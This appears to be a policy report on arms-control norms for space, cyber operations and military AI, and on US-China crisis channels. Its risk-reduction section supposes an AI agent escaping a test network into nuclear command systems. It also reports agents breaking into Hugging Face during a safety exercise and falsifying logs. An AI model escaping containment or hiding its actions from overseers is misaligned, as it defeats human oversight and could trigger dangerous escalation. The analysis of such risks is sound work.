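Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, with a tipping point between the first and the second. The table shows what happens at each stage and what evidence would suggest that a norm had reached it.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners and a few governments try to persuade others that a practice is wrong. | Adopters are few and mostly have strong advocates at home. Other governments ignore the norm or openly reject it. |
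| Tipping point | A critical mass of states adopts the norm. | About a third of all states have joined, including some whose conduct matters most. |
| Cascade | Other states join to conform, to gain legitimacy or to be well thought of. | States join quickly without pressure at home, and those that break the norm feel they must explain themselves. |
| Internalisation | States comply as a matter of routine. | Officials no longer debate the practice, and professional training takes the norm for granted. |

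States can start adopting a norm much faster at the tipping point. Campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, some without domestic pressure. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa Convention that December.

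In both cases the change came when about a third of existing states had joined, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip earlier. They call this finding tentative and admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens. Both campaigns succeeded, so they can't show how often a norm reaches a third of states and then stalls.

Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support in 1997 mattered more than support from a country that had no mines. But the norm spread even though the United States refused to join, which suggests that a norm cascade needs some critical states but not all.

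Norms can also weaken. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted to promote the Ottawa Convention amid reports that several countries planned to leave it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had decided to withdraw, citing the military threat from Russia.

### Acts rather than arsenals

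Most of the norms that governments have proposed for new military technologies concern behaviour. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) calls this approach behavioural arms control and defines it as informal initiatives that reduce military risks by focusing on the actions that can lead to escalation, rather than on capabilities. For example, a military cyber unit may exist for years without causing a crisis, but it could cause one within an hour by breaking into a rival's nuclear command network. A behavioural rule would prohibit the break-in but still allow the state to have the unit.

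Kühn and Williams have China particularly in mind, since Beijing refuses to discuss verifiable limits on its nuclear forces. Rules of conduct do not require such limits. Two countries with very unequal arsenals can accept the same rule, such as giving notice of missile launches, without first agreeing on a fair ratio of forces. Informal rules also do not have to pass the US Senate, where partisan division has made treaties very hard to approve. Rules of conduct can be legally binding, however. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, an executive agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, set rules for how their warships should behave near each other.

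Kühn and Williams's proposal differs from older confidence-building measures, which also dealt with exercises and deployments, in its emphasis on responsibility. States would give up conduct that most armed forces would regard as destabilising, whoever did it. Kühn and Williams concede that this leaves open who decides what counts as responsible, and whose interests the decision serves. The United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, and research on informal institutions suggests that such institutions constrain powerful states less than treaties do. Kühn and Williams respond that the United States needs support from countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which could use that need to influence the rules.

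Almost any government will call itself responsible. *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025) described Russia as a "responsible participant in outer space activities" four years after the country destroyed a satellite and scattered debris across low orbit.

Pakistan raised a related complaint in November 2025, when it abstained as a UN committee voted by 165 to 7 to keep "responsible behaviours" in space on its agenda. According to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), Pakistan's delegate warned that the idea of responsible behaviour could be politicised without verifiable criteria, and objected that the initiative ignored weapons designed for fighting in space.

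The complaint about weapons has some merit. A state can obey every rule of conduct while it builds up its forces, then break the rules on the first day of a war. Behavioural arms control is therefore most useful in peacetime and in crises that neither government wants to turn into a war. The complaint about criteria is easier to answer, because states can choose rules against acts that leave evidence everyone can see.

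### Destructive anti-satellite tests

A destructive direct-ascent test leaves a lot of evidence, because a missile launched from Earth hits a satellite and breaks it into fragments that radars in many countries can track. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out such tests, always against their own satellites.

On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed a dead military satellite, Cosmos 1408, with a missile. The seven people on the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules that day. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021), published the same day, reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The count later passed 1,800, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. In June 2022 the station had to change its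 orbit to avoid a fragment.

China's test of January 2007 left longer-lasting debris. It produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Only about 67 pieces from the Russian test remained by February 2024, according to another Secure World Foundation paper. The main reason is altitude. China hit its target at about 860 kilometres, where the air is too thin to slow fragments much, while Russia hit Cosmos 1408 at about 480 kilometres. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 2,773 pieces still in orbit from the tests of all four countries, so roughly nine in ten come from the Chinese test.

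In April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests and wanted to make this a norm. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). A government could hardly hide a test, since warning satellites detect a launch's heat and radars then find the debris.

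The pledge is worded narrowly. It still allows a state to test the same missile against a simulated target, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out, and to develop such weapons or fire them in a war. It also does not cover lasers, jamming, cyber operations or satellites that attack other satellites. In recent conflicts, armed forces have used only non-destructive means against space systems, such as jamming and cyber operations, according to Secure World Foundation. A missile strike has little military appeal by comparison, because everyone can see who launched it, the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite achieves little against a network of hundreds. The United States therefore gave up little by making the pledge, but other states also have a selfish reason to follow it.

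In December 2022, the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9. Russia and China were among the nine opponents (Via Satellite, 2022), and India abstained. Harris said the vote was "helping establish this as an international norm for space" (SpaceNews). By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the pledge themselves, beginning with Canada.

Whether the norm has reached its tipping point depends on what counts as adopting it. The 155 votes came from four-fifths of UN members, far more than a third, while the 38 pledges came from only a fifth. At least 117 governments voted for the resolution but have not made the pledge it asks for. Most of them have no missile that could reach a satellite and may see no point in renouncing one, but for the same reason, voting for the resolution did not require them to give anything up. The critical states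 are the four that have carried out tests, and only one of them has made the pledge, so on that basis the norm is still emerging.

Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States, Britain and France reject their draft because it doesn't define a space weapon or provide a way to check compliance. The division persisted at UN talks in July 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). Some delegations wanted to make the ban on destructive tests legally binding, while others thought a focus on tests left out the development, deployment and use of weapons.

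An interceptor built to stop a warhead needs much the same rocket, guidance and sensors as an anti-satellite missile, and a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can typically lift the same payload about 1,000 kilometres straight up. Satellites are in some ways easier targets than warheads because they follow predictable paths and carry no decoys. The United States can therefore keep its pledge and still practise most of the skills it would need to shoot down a satellite by testing its missile defences. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little of value.

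The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the pledge, but it has stopped promoting it. In July 2026 the American delegation told a UN working group that it preferred voluntary rules and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space. None of them mentioned the pledge, the Lowy Institute notes. Trump's new space policy does not mention the existing international rules for space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

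Congress has not written the pledge into law either, although it did something similar in 1985, when it barred the United States from testing weapons against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from such tests.

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States has weapons in orbit but did not say what they are (Los Angeles Times, *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing*, 2026). Deploying them does not breach the pledge, which covers only missiles fired from below, but the deployment makes it harder for Washington to present itself as the leader of a campaign for restraint in space.

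### The eleven cyber norms

Cyber norms have far wider support than the test moratorium, and states have broken them much more often. In June 2015, a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology. The General Assembly then agreed by consensus to call on all states to be guided by them.

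Christopher Ford, then a senior US arms control official, explained the American reasoning in a speech, *Rules, Norms, and Community* (Ford 2019). He contrasted "regulatory" arms control, which restricts particular weapons, with "normative" arms control, which sets expectations about conduct. The regulatory form suits cyber tools badly because private firms and criminals also have them, and because they change too quickly for a list of restricted tools to stay current. The 2015 norms focus on effects, so they should still apply as the tools change.

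Three of the eleven norms show how much their effect depends on their wording. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, "contrary to its obligations under international law". The qualification matters because the laws of war allow attacks on some infrastructure that serves an enemy's armed forces. The word "intentionally" also matters, because malicious software often spreads further than its creators intended.

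Another norm is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A government that shelters hackers therefore bears some responsibility even if it does not give them orders. A third norm protects the emergency teams that repair computer systems after an attack, much as the laws of war protect medics. It is the clearest of the three, because a state only needs to know whether its target is such a team. The other eight include respecting human rights online, protecting one's own infrastructure, reporting software flaws responsibly and helping other states that come under attack.

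In December 2015, six months after the norm on infrastructure was agreed, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread around the world and stopped ports, factories and hospital systems. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe and cut the remote link to some 5,800 German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia for all three attacks, and Russia denied responsibility.

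These cases differ in how clearly they break the norm. The attack on the Ukrainian grid clearly breaks it. Russia could have argued that it never intended NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine, but this would have meant admitting to causing the damage inside. The Ukrainian army used Viasat's network, so a lawyer might defend the attack on it as a lawful act of war, at least if the legality of the invasion itself is set aside.

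Intrusions that cause no damage may not break the norm. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for China had hidden in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies believed that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future conflict. China denied it. Since the hackers had not damaged anything, the 2015 wording did not clearly forbid what they did, although this is probably the kind of intrusion that the norm's supporters most want to prevent.

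The norm on territory has a more mixed record. In May 2021, criminals whom the United States believed to be in Russia hacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days. President Biden did not accuse the Russian government of the attack but said it had some responsibility to deal with the criminals. In January 2022, Russia arrested 14 members of another criminal group at American request, and US officials believed that one of them had carried out the pipeline attack. The arrests appeared to comply with the norm, but the cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

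A norm depends on other states judging those who break it, and in cyberspace they often do not know who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the code with that used in earlier attacks, trace the servers that controlled it and look for clues such as the hackers' working hours. An attacker can fake some of these clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence.

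Governments can often reach a firmer conclusion with secret intelligence, but they are reluctant to publish it. A country without strong intelligence services then has to decide whether to trust the accuser, and it may find it safer to say nothing. The 2015 report also advised states to substantiate any accusation against another state, but it did not specify how much proof would be enough.

Attribution has also been slow. The United States and the United Kingdom publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya after eight months and for the Viasat attack after two and a half months. The United States did not charge Russian officers over the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid until October 2020. Condemning an attack years later probably does little to deter the next one, but governments now attribute attacks faster and often do so jointly. In 2019 the United States and more than 25 partners declared that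 there "must be consequences for bad behavior in cyberspace", as Ford recounts, and the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks the following year.

The UN has turned a series of temporary negotiations into a permanent forum. A working group open to all member states met from 2021 to 2025 and created, among other things, a directory of national contact points. In its final week, in July 2025, it agreed by consensus to set up a Global Mechanism to continue its work from 2026. The mechanism has two thematic groups and holds plenary sessions every year and a review conference every five years.

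Finnemore and Sikkink expect a standing institution to help a norm by clarifying what counts as a violation and by giving states a procedure for coordinating their disapproval. The Global Mechanism could clarify, for example, whether hiding in a power company's network is acceptable. It is unlikely to help states coordinate their disapproval, because it takes decisions by consensus and any state accused of an attack could block a finding against it. Governments will have to keep making accusations alone or with allies, which the accused can easily dismiss as partisan.

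### Military AI

In February 2023 the United States issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, usually called the Political Declaration. It calls on states to review AI weapons for compliance with the law, train the people who use them, test them throughout their service life, and ensure that operators can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses. Almost 50 states, but not Russia or China, had endorsed it by the end of that year. Kühn and Williams note that not all of the endorsing states were close American allies.

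The first draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed this clause from the final version of November 2023, although it had already adopted the same policy for its own forces.

The United States launched the declaration at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which have their own outcome documents. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that more than 50 states endorsed the 2023 "Call to Action", including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

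The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was attended by 85 states, but only 35 had endorsed the "Pathways to Action" when it closed. Neither the United States nor China was among them. The number had risen to 40 by the end of the month, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The late endorsements narrowed the gap with the Seoul document, but that document came within a few states of a third of the UN's membership, while the Spanish one has less than a quarter.

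The fall may not mean that governments have changed their minds about the principles. RSIS attributes part of it to a delay of several months before the summit and to worsening relations between the United States and Europe. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had also sponsored. It received 167 votes in favour and five against, including those of the United States and Russia. The resolution mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva, so states committed to little by supporting it. The UN holds separate talks on autonomous weapons.

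American conduct is more telling than the total. The United States wrote the Political Declaration and endorsed the first two REAIM texts, then declined the third and voted against a UN resolution for further discussion. China has also moved away from REAIM, but it neither opposed the UN resolution nor abstained. A campaign for a norm can survive the loss of its first sponsor, as the campaign to ban land mines did. However, military AI depends much more on these two countries than land mines did, and a norm that neither accepts would leave out the armed forces most likely to lead in the field.

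Another vote on the same day in December 2025 shows that states can make a promise without accepting a norm. The General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had jointly declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

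The resolution covers the whole command system, while their declaration covers only the decision to launch, and this could explain some of the opposition. RSIS offers a simpler explanation, that nuclear powers do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. A government can later change a policy it has only described as its own, but doing so becomes harder once it accepts that other states may demand that policy of it.

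Breaches of the AI texts, unlike breaches of the norms on space and cyber operations, would also rarely be visible. Other governments can observe a cloud of debris or a power cut, but they cannot see whether an army tested its targeting software properly or trained the officers who use it. No government seems to have publicly accused another of breaking the Political Declaration, more likely because outsiders cannot detect breaches than because every government complies.

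### Denials, excuses and silence

One objection is that a norm is only words if states can break it without penalty. Russia has faced sanctions and indictments over its cyberattacks, but these have not stopped the attacks. On this view, states follow norms only when it already suits their interests, so the norms themselves do not change what states do.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm can exist even where states do not fully comply with it. They look for evidence of norms in how governments justify their actions. In the 1990s, the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea. If nobody had thought the mines were wrong, it would have had nothing to explain. They also say the evidence for a norm must be separate from the behaviour it is supposed to change. If the only evidence for a norm against attacking power grids were that states seldom attack them, the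 norm could not also explain their restraint.

By this standard, an expectation against creating debris existed well before the American pledge of 2022. The United States, India and Russia had each destroyed one of their own satellites by then, and none of them claimed a right to fill an orbit with debris. The United States explained in 2008 that its satellite was falling and carried toxic fuel. India said in 2019 that it had chosen a low altitude so that the debris would fall to Earth within weeks. Russia admitted its 2021 test but maintained that the fragments endangered nobody.

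The excuses of 2008 and 2019 are good evidence because both governments had made them credible by hitting their targets below 300 kilometres, where most fragments fall out of orbit quickly. China has tested anti-satellite missiles several times since 2007 without destroying another satellite. It may have been responding to the criticism or trying to protect its own growing number of satellites, and the two motives are difficult to separate.

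The absence of destructive tests since the pledge is only weak evidence that the pledge has worked. Four countries carried out one such test each in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or about 0.27 a year. That rate would produce about 1.2 tests in the four years and eight months since April 2022. If tests occurred at random, the chance of seeing none would be e<sup>−1.2</sup>, or about 30 per cent, even if the pledge had changed nothing. This is a rough estimate from very few cases, but it suggests that the absence of tests would have to last at least another decade to be strong evidence that the norm works.

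Denials are weaker evidence of a norm than excuses, especially for cyber operations. Russia's denial that it attacked the Ukrainian grid is consistent with a norm against such attacks, since it avoids defending them. But a state with no respect for the norm would also deny them, to avoid sanctions and protect its methods. Spies denied their operations long before cyber norms were drafted. Showing that a norm influenced a state would require a case in which the state concealed or excused an act with nothing else to gain from doing so.

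Private conversations can help distinguish the two. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a closed meeting with Americans, had indirectly linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The Americans took this as an admission and a warning. If they were right, China denied the intrusions publicly to avoid open blame but was willing to use them as a threat in private. The norm may have affected what China said in public, but it did not remove the hackers from the networks.

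Open boasting about an act is evidence against a norm prohibiting it. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas. He did not specify whether this meant a cyber operation, nor did he argue that the power supply was a legitimate military target, as the United States could have done. In early December 2026, after Reuters reported that China had tested a weapon for attacking satellites, China's foreign ministry restated its opposition to weapons in space. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test* quotes Trump's response that "we test weapons in space" and that the United States was ahead.

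Trump's answer suggests that his administration sees nothing shameful in testing space weapons in general. It does not show what he thinks of the narrower norm against blowing up satellites with missiles from Earth, since he did not defend doing that.

Another measure of a norm's strength is how other governments react to an offender, particularly a friendly one. After India's anti-satellite test in 2019, the head of NASA called it a "terrible, terrible thing", but the State Department was much milder and stressed its cooperation with India. Washington condemned Russia far more severely for its test in 2021. The Russian test created more long-lived debris, which might justify the difference. If India carried out another destructive test, the American response would show fairly clearly whether Washington objects to such tests or mainly to Russia and China.

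## Risk reduction

Risk reduction covers steps that make an unwanted war less likely or less harmful. A government can keep all its promises and still end up in such a war through an accident, a misreading or a clash that escalates. Risk reduction addresses these causes rather than the weapons themselves. A state could lower the risk by installing a backup communications link without giving up any missiles, and scrapping half its missiles would not necessarily lower it.

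Many of these paths involve inadvertent escalation, in which a party worsens a conflict by taking a step that it did not expect to have that effect.

### From a stray program to a nuclear decision

Suppose American and Chinese warships are confronting each other near Taiwan. Meanwhile, an American company is testing how well an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, can find weaknesses in software. The agent escapes from its test network and breaks into a Chinese satellite operator. Some of the operator's satellites carry messages for China's nuclear forces along with ordinary military traffic, so the agent is now inside China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, although nobody directed it there.

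The operator's staff see an unknown program copying passwords and changing settings. It could be an accident, espionage or the start of an attack, and American officials may not know about it. American and Chinese experts fear that such an incident could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to The Straits Times. China's automatic defences might disable the American servers from which the intrusion came. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that the other country could mistake such a response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

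If a satellite link then failed, Chinese leaders would have to consider that an order to retaliate the next day might not reach their missiles. They might move mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. On American satellite images, this would look much like preparation for a launch. AI could add to the pressure if either government's advisers used it to suggest responses. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that some language models, including China's DeepSeek, have leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

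This scenario is hypothetical, but its first step has already happened in civilian networks. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. False logs would make it even harder for a victim to find out in time what an intruder had done.

| Point on the path | What could stop it there | Who has to act |
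|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a network that serves nuclear forces | Separate networks and better defences | The owner |
| A rival considers breaking in deliberately | A declared red line | The owner |
| The victim cannot tell an accident from an attack | An explanation over a crisis line | Both governments |
| Automatic defences respond to each other | A human decision before any counterattack | Each government for its own forces |
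| A nuclear communications link fails | Spare links on other satellites | The owner |
| Each government misreads the other's precautions | Earlier talks about how each behaves in a crisis | Both governments |

Much depends on whether a credible explanation arrives while the victim can still safely wait. A government that can wait six hours does not have to guess if the explanation takes two hours, but it has to decide without one if the explanation takes two days. Spare links let the government wait longer, and crisis lines help it get an explanation sooner.

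### Steps a state can take alone

Péczeli recommends that nuclear-armed states protect their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with safeguards, backups and better procedures. Procedures can matter as much as equipment. On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defence falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training program was running in the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no launch, and called off the alarm within minutes without needing an explanation from the Soviet Union.

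Backup links help most when they cannot all fail for the same reason. If an attack had a one-in-five chance of disabling each of three links, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 125. But if all three used the same flawed software, a single intrusion could disable them together, and the chance of losing all three could be close to one in five. A state that buys more of the same equipment may therefore gain little protection against cyberattack.

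Péczeli also suggests placing small transponders for nuclear communications on satellites that serve other purposes. Losing one satellite would then disrupt nuclear communications less, so a government would have less reason to treat the loss as the start of a nuclear war. However, because more satellites would carry nuclear messages, a rival attacking an ordinary communications satellite would be more likely to hit part of the nuclear system. The measure probably reduces risk only if there is enough spare capacity for a government to lose several satellites without alarm.

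A state should usually welcome improvements to a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States is safer if Chinese leaders trust their communications, because they then have less reason to launch early. Military planners who hope to disable an enemy's nuclear forces in a war may disagree, since these improvements make their task harder. But a state can protect its own NC3 without anyone else's agreement, which makes this the easiest form of risk reduction to carry out.

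To deter deliberate attacks, Péczeli wants nuclear-armed states to announce their thresholds for escalation so that rivals understand the danger of attacking NC3 and critical infrastructure. The American threshold is rather vague. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, still current, leaves open a nuclear response to strategic-level non-nuclear attacks of "high consequence", which may include cyberattacks. The previous review, in 2018, named attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

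A vague red line may deter a wider range of attacks, but a rival could cross it by mistake. A precise one reduces that danger and also lets the rival judge how far it can probably go. The government that declared it may then feel obliged to respond to an intrusion it would rather ignore. Neither kind of red line has any effect on an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack. To address accidents, a government would need to say how it would investigate before responding, and few governments do so in declarations of this kind.

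### Threat talks and gift baskets

Joint measures require some agreement on which acts are dangerous. Péczeli therefore starts with regular talks among nuclear powers about how each sees the threat from new technologies. She suggests a working group of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, or wider forums that include states without nuclear weapons. If American officials learned, for example, that China regarded any intrusion into a certain kind of satellite as a nuclear matter, they could warn their cyber units before a crisis.

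Risk-reduction talks are easy to interrupt. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin set up a Strategic Stability Dialogue in June 2021, with plenary meetings and technical working groups. Péczeli recounts that American and Russian delegations met only three times before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended the talks. China has been wary of similar invitations, partly because it suspects that the United States wants to expose China's weaknesses and restrict China's modernisation.

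States with such different fears may never agree on a single list of measures. Péczeli proposes borrowing "gift basket" diplomacy from the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, which dealt with protecting nuclear material from theft. A group of governments would draft a package of commitments, and others could join the packages they liked without delaying the rest. At the 2014 summit, 35 states promised to apply international security guidelines at home. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join then, but China and India did two years later.

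For NC3, one basket might contain a promise to keep a person between an automatic defence and a counterattack, and another a promise to answer messages within an hour. Willing governments can start while hesitant ones join later, but governments tend to choose commitments they already meet. A basket on answering messages would achieve little if 30 states without nuclear weapons joined it and China did not.

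### How crisis lines work

Before 1963, the US and Soviet governments had no fast, private way to communicate. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin could only hope that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, important messages took hours to arrive. Partly to save time, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles.

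The hotline the two governments agreed on the following June used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving government translated the text, which gave both time to think and left a record of the exact words. Operators tested the line around the clock. A leader could use it to explain an ambiguous act before the other had to interpret it, but the explanation could be false, and the other leader didn't have to accept it.

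The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked well in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

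The hotline's record in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is more mixed, because a crisis line does not help much when a government is raising the risk on purpose. US and Soviet leaders used the hotline to discuss a ceasefire that was breaking down. But on 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent his most threatening message through the Soviet embassy instead. It warned that the Soviet Union might act alone. That night the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert without first using the hotline to explain why, because it wanted Moscow to notice and worry.

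In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchange messages in standard formats day and night but do not negotiate. Most of the messages are notices that arms control agreements require, so the connection is in regular use before a crisis begins. War on the Rocks reports that in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents.

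President Barack Obama used this channel on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia acknowledged the message the next day but replied only after the vote, when it denied the accusation. By the time of the warning, hackers had already stolen and published Democratic Party emails. American officials also feared tampering with voting systems, but no evidence emerged that anyone had changed votes. The warning may have helped deter Russia from changing votes, or Russia may never have planned to. The exchange shows only that the channel could deliver a warning within hours.

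Researchers have trouble judging how well crisis lines between governments work because, as Lawfare points out, governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line. The known cases suggest that a line is most useful when both governments want to avoid a fight and one of them has done something the other might misread.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. According to Lawfare, the military hotline helped in 2020, when American defence officials used it to reassure Beijing after learning that China feared an American attack.

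On other occasions Beijing did not respond. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

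Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences to how the Chinese government works. In an article cited by The Straits Times, she writes that junior officers have little authority to respond on their own, and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has chosen a position, which may take days or longer. The 2023 refusal was also a protest, since the defence ministry gave a political reason for it. A faster or more secure line would not solve either problem.

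The delay matters more for AI incidents than it did for the balloon, which drifted across North America for days. An answer that takes two days would come far too late for a commander who thinks an intruder is disabling his nuclear communications.

### The AI incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue came under the two countries' existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

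The officials proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes two kinds of message it could carry. One would warn of a rogue AI system detected anywhere in the world. The other would tell the rival that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack.

The agreement that followed the summit on 25 September is much shorter. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two decisions and adds no details on how the channel would work.

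The matching texts make this firmer than the two governments' understanding on human control of military AI, but they specify almost nothing about the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed the next day that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what the notices would contain. Nearly eight weeks later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

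Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him as saying that each government should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing. Perry World House notes that companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices. The two governments could therefore discuss these without revealing military secrets, which may make testing one of the easier subjects.

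Analysts disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command.

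Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and staff who receive a notice every day may overlook a serious one. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices but might exclude an agent that has entered a nuclear network and not yet caused damage. The proposals would work better together. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about escaped agents, and any intrusion into NC3 could be reported directly to leaders, whether or not it had caused harm.

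Governments can apply either threshold only if they know about incidents. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry information about missiles and bases that governments own, but private companies run the most advanced AI systems. Al-Sayed points out that American regulation is light and that some recent intrusions became public only because companies reported them. She considers a channel on the nuclear model pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. Triolo likewise thinks both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents.

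Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some incidents, but the channel can operate before they are in place. Even without a law requiring companies to report, Washington could send a useful warning about an agent that its own agencies had found, but it could not assure Beijing that the absence of a warning meant that nothing had happened.

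It is also unclear which officials would answer. The Straits Times reports that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility on the American side. The finance and trade officials who run the dialogue have regular access to both leaders, but they don't command military cyber units, and a trade dispute could interrupt their work. Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents, which would reach the right people faster but might go unanswered, as the existing military line has.

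Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, then gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published results from the dialogue or announced that the channel was open. The channel was therefore agreed but not working, and had no public record of use.

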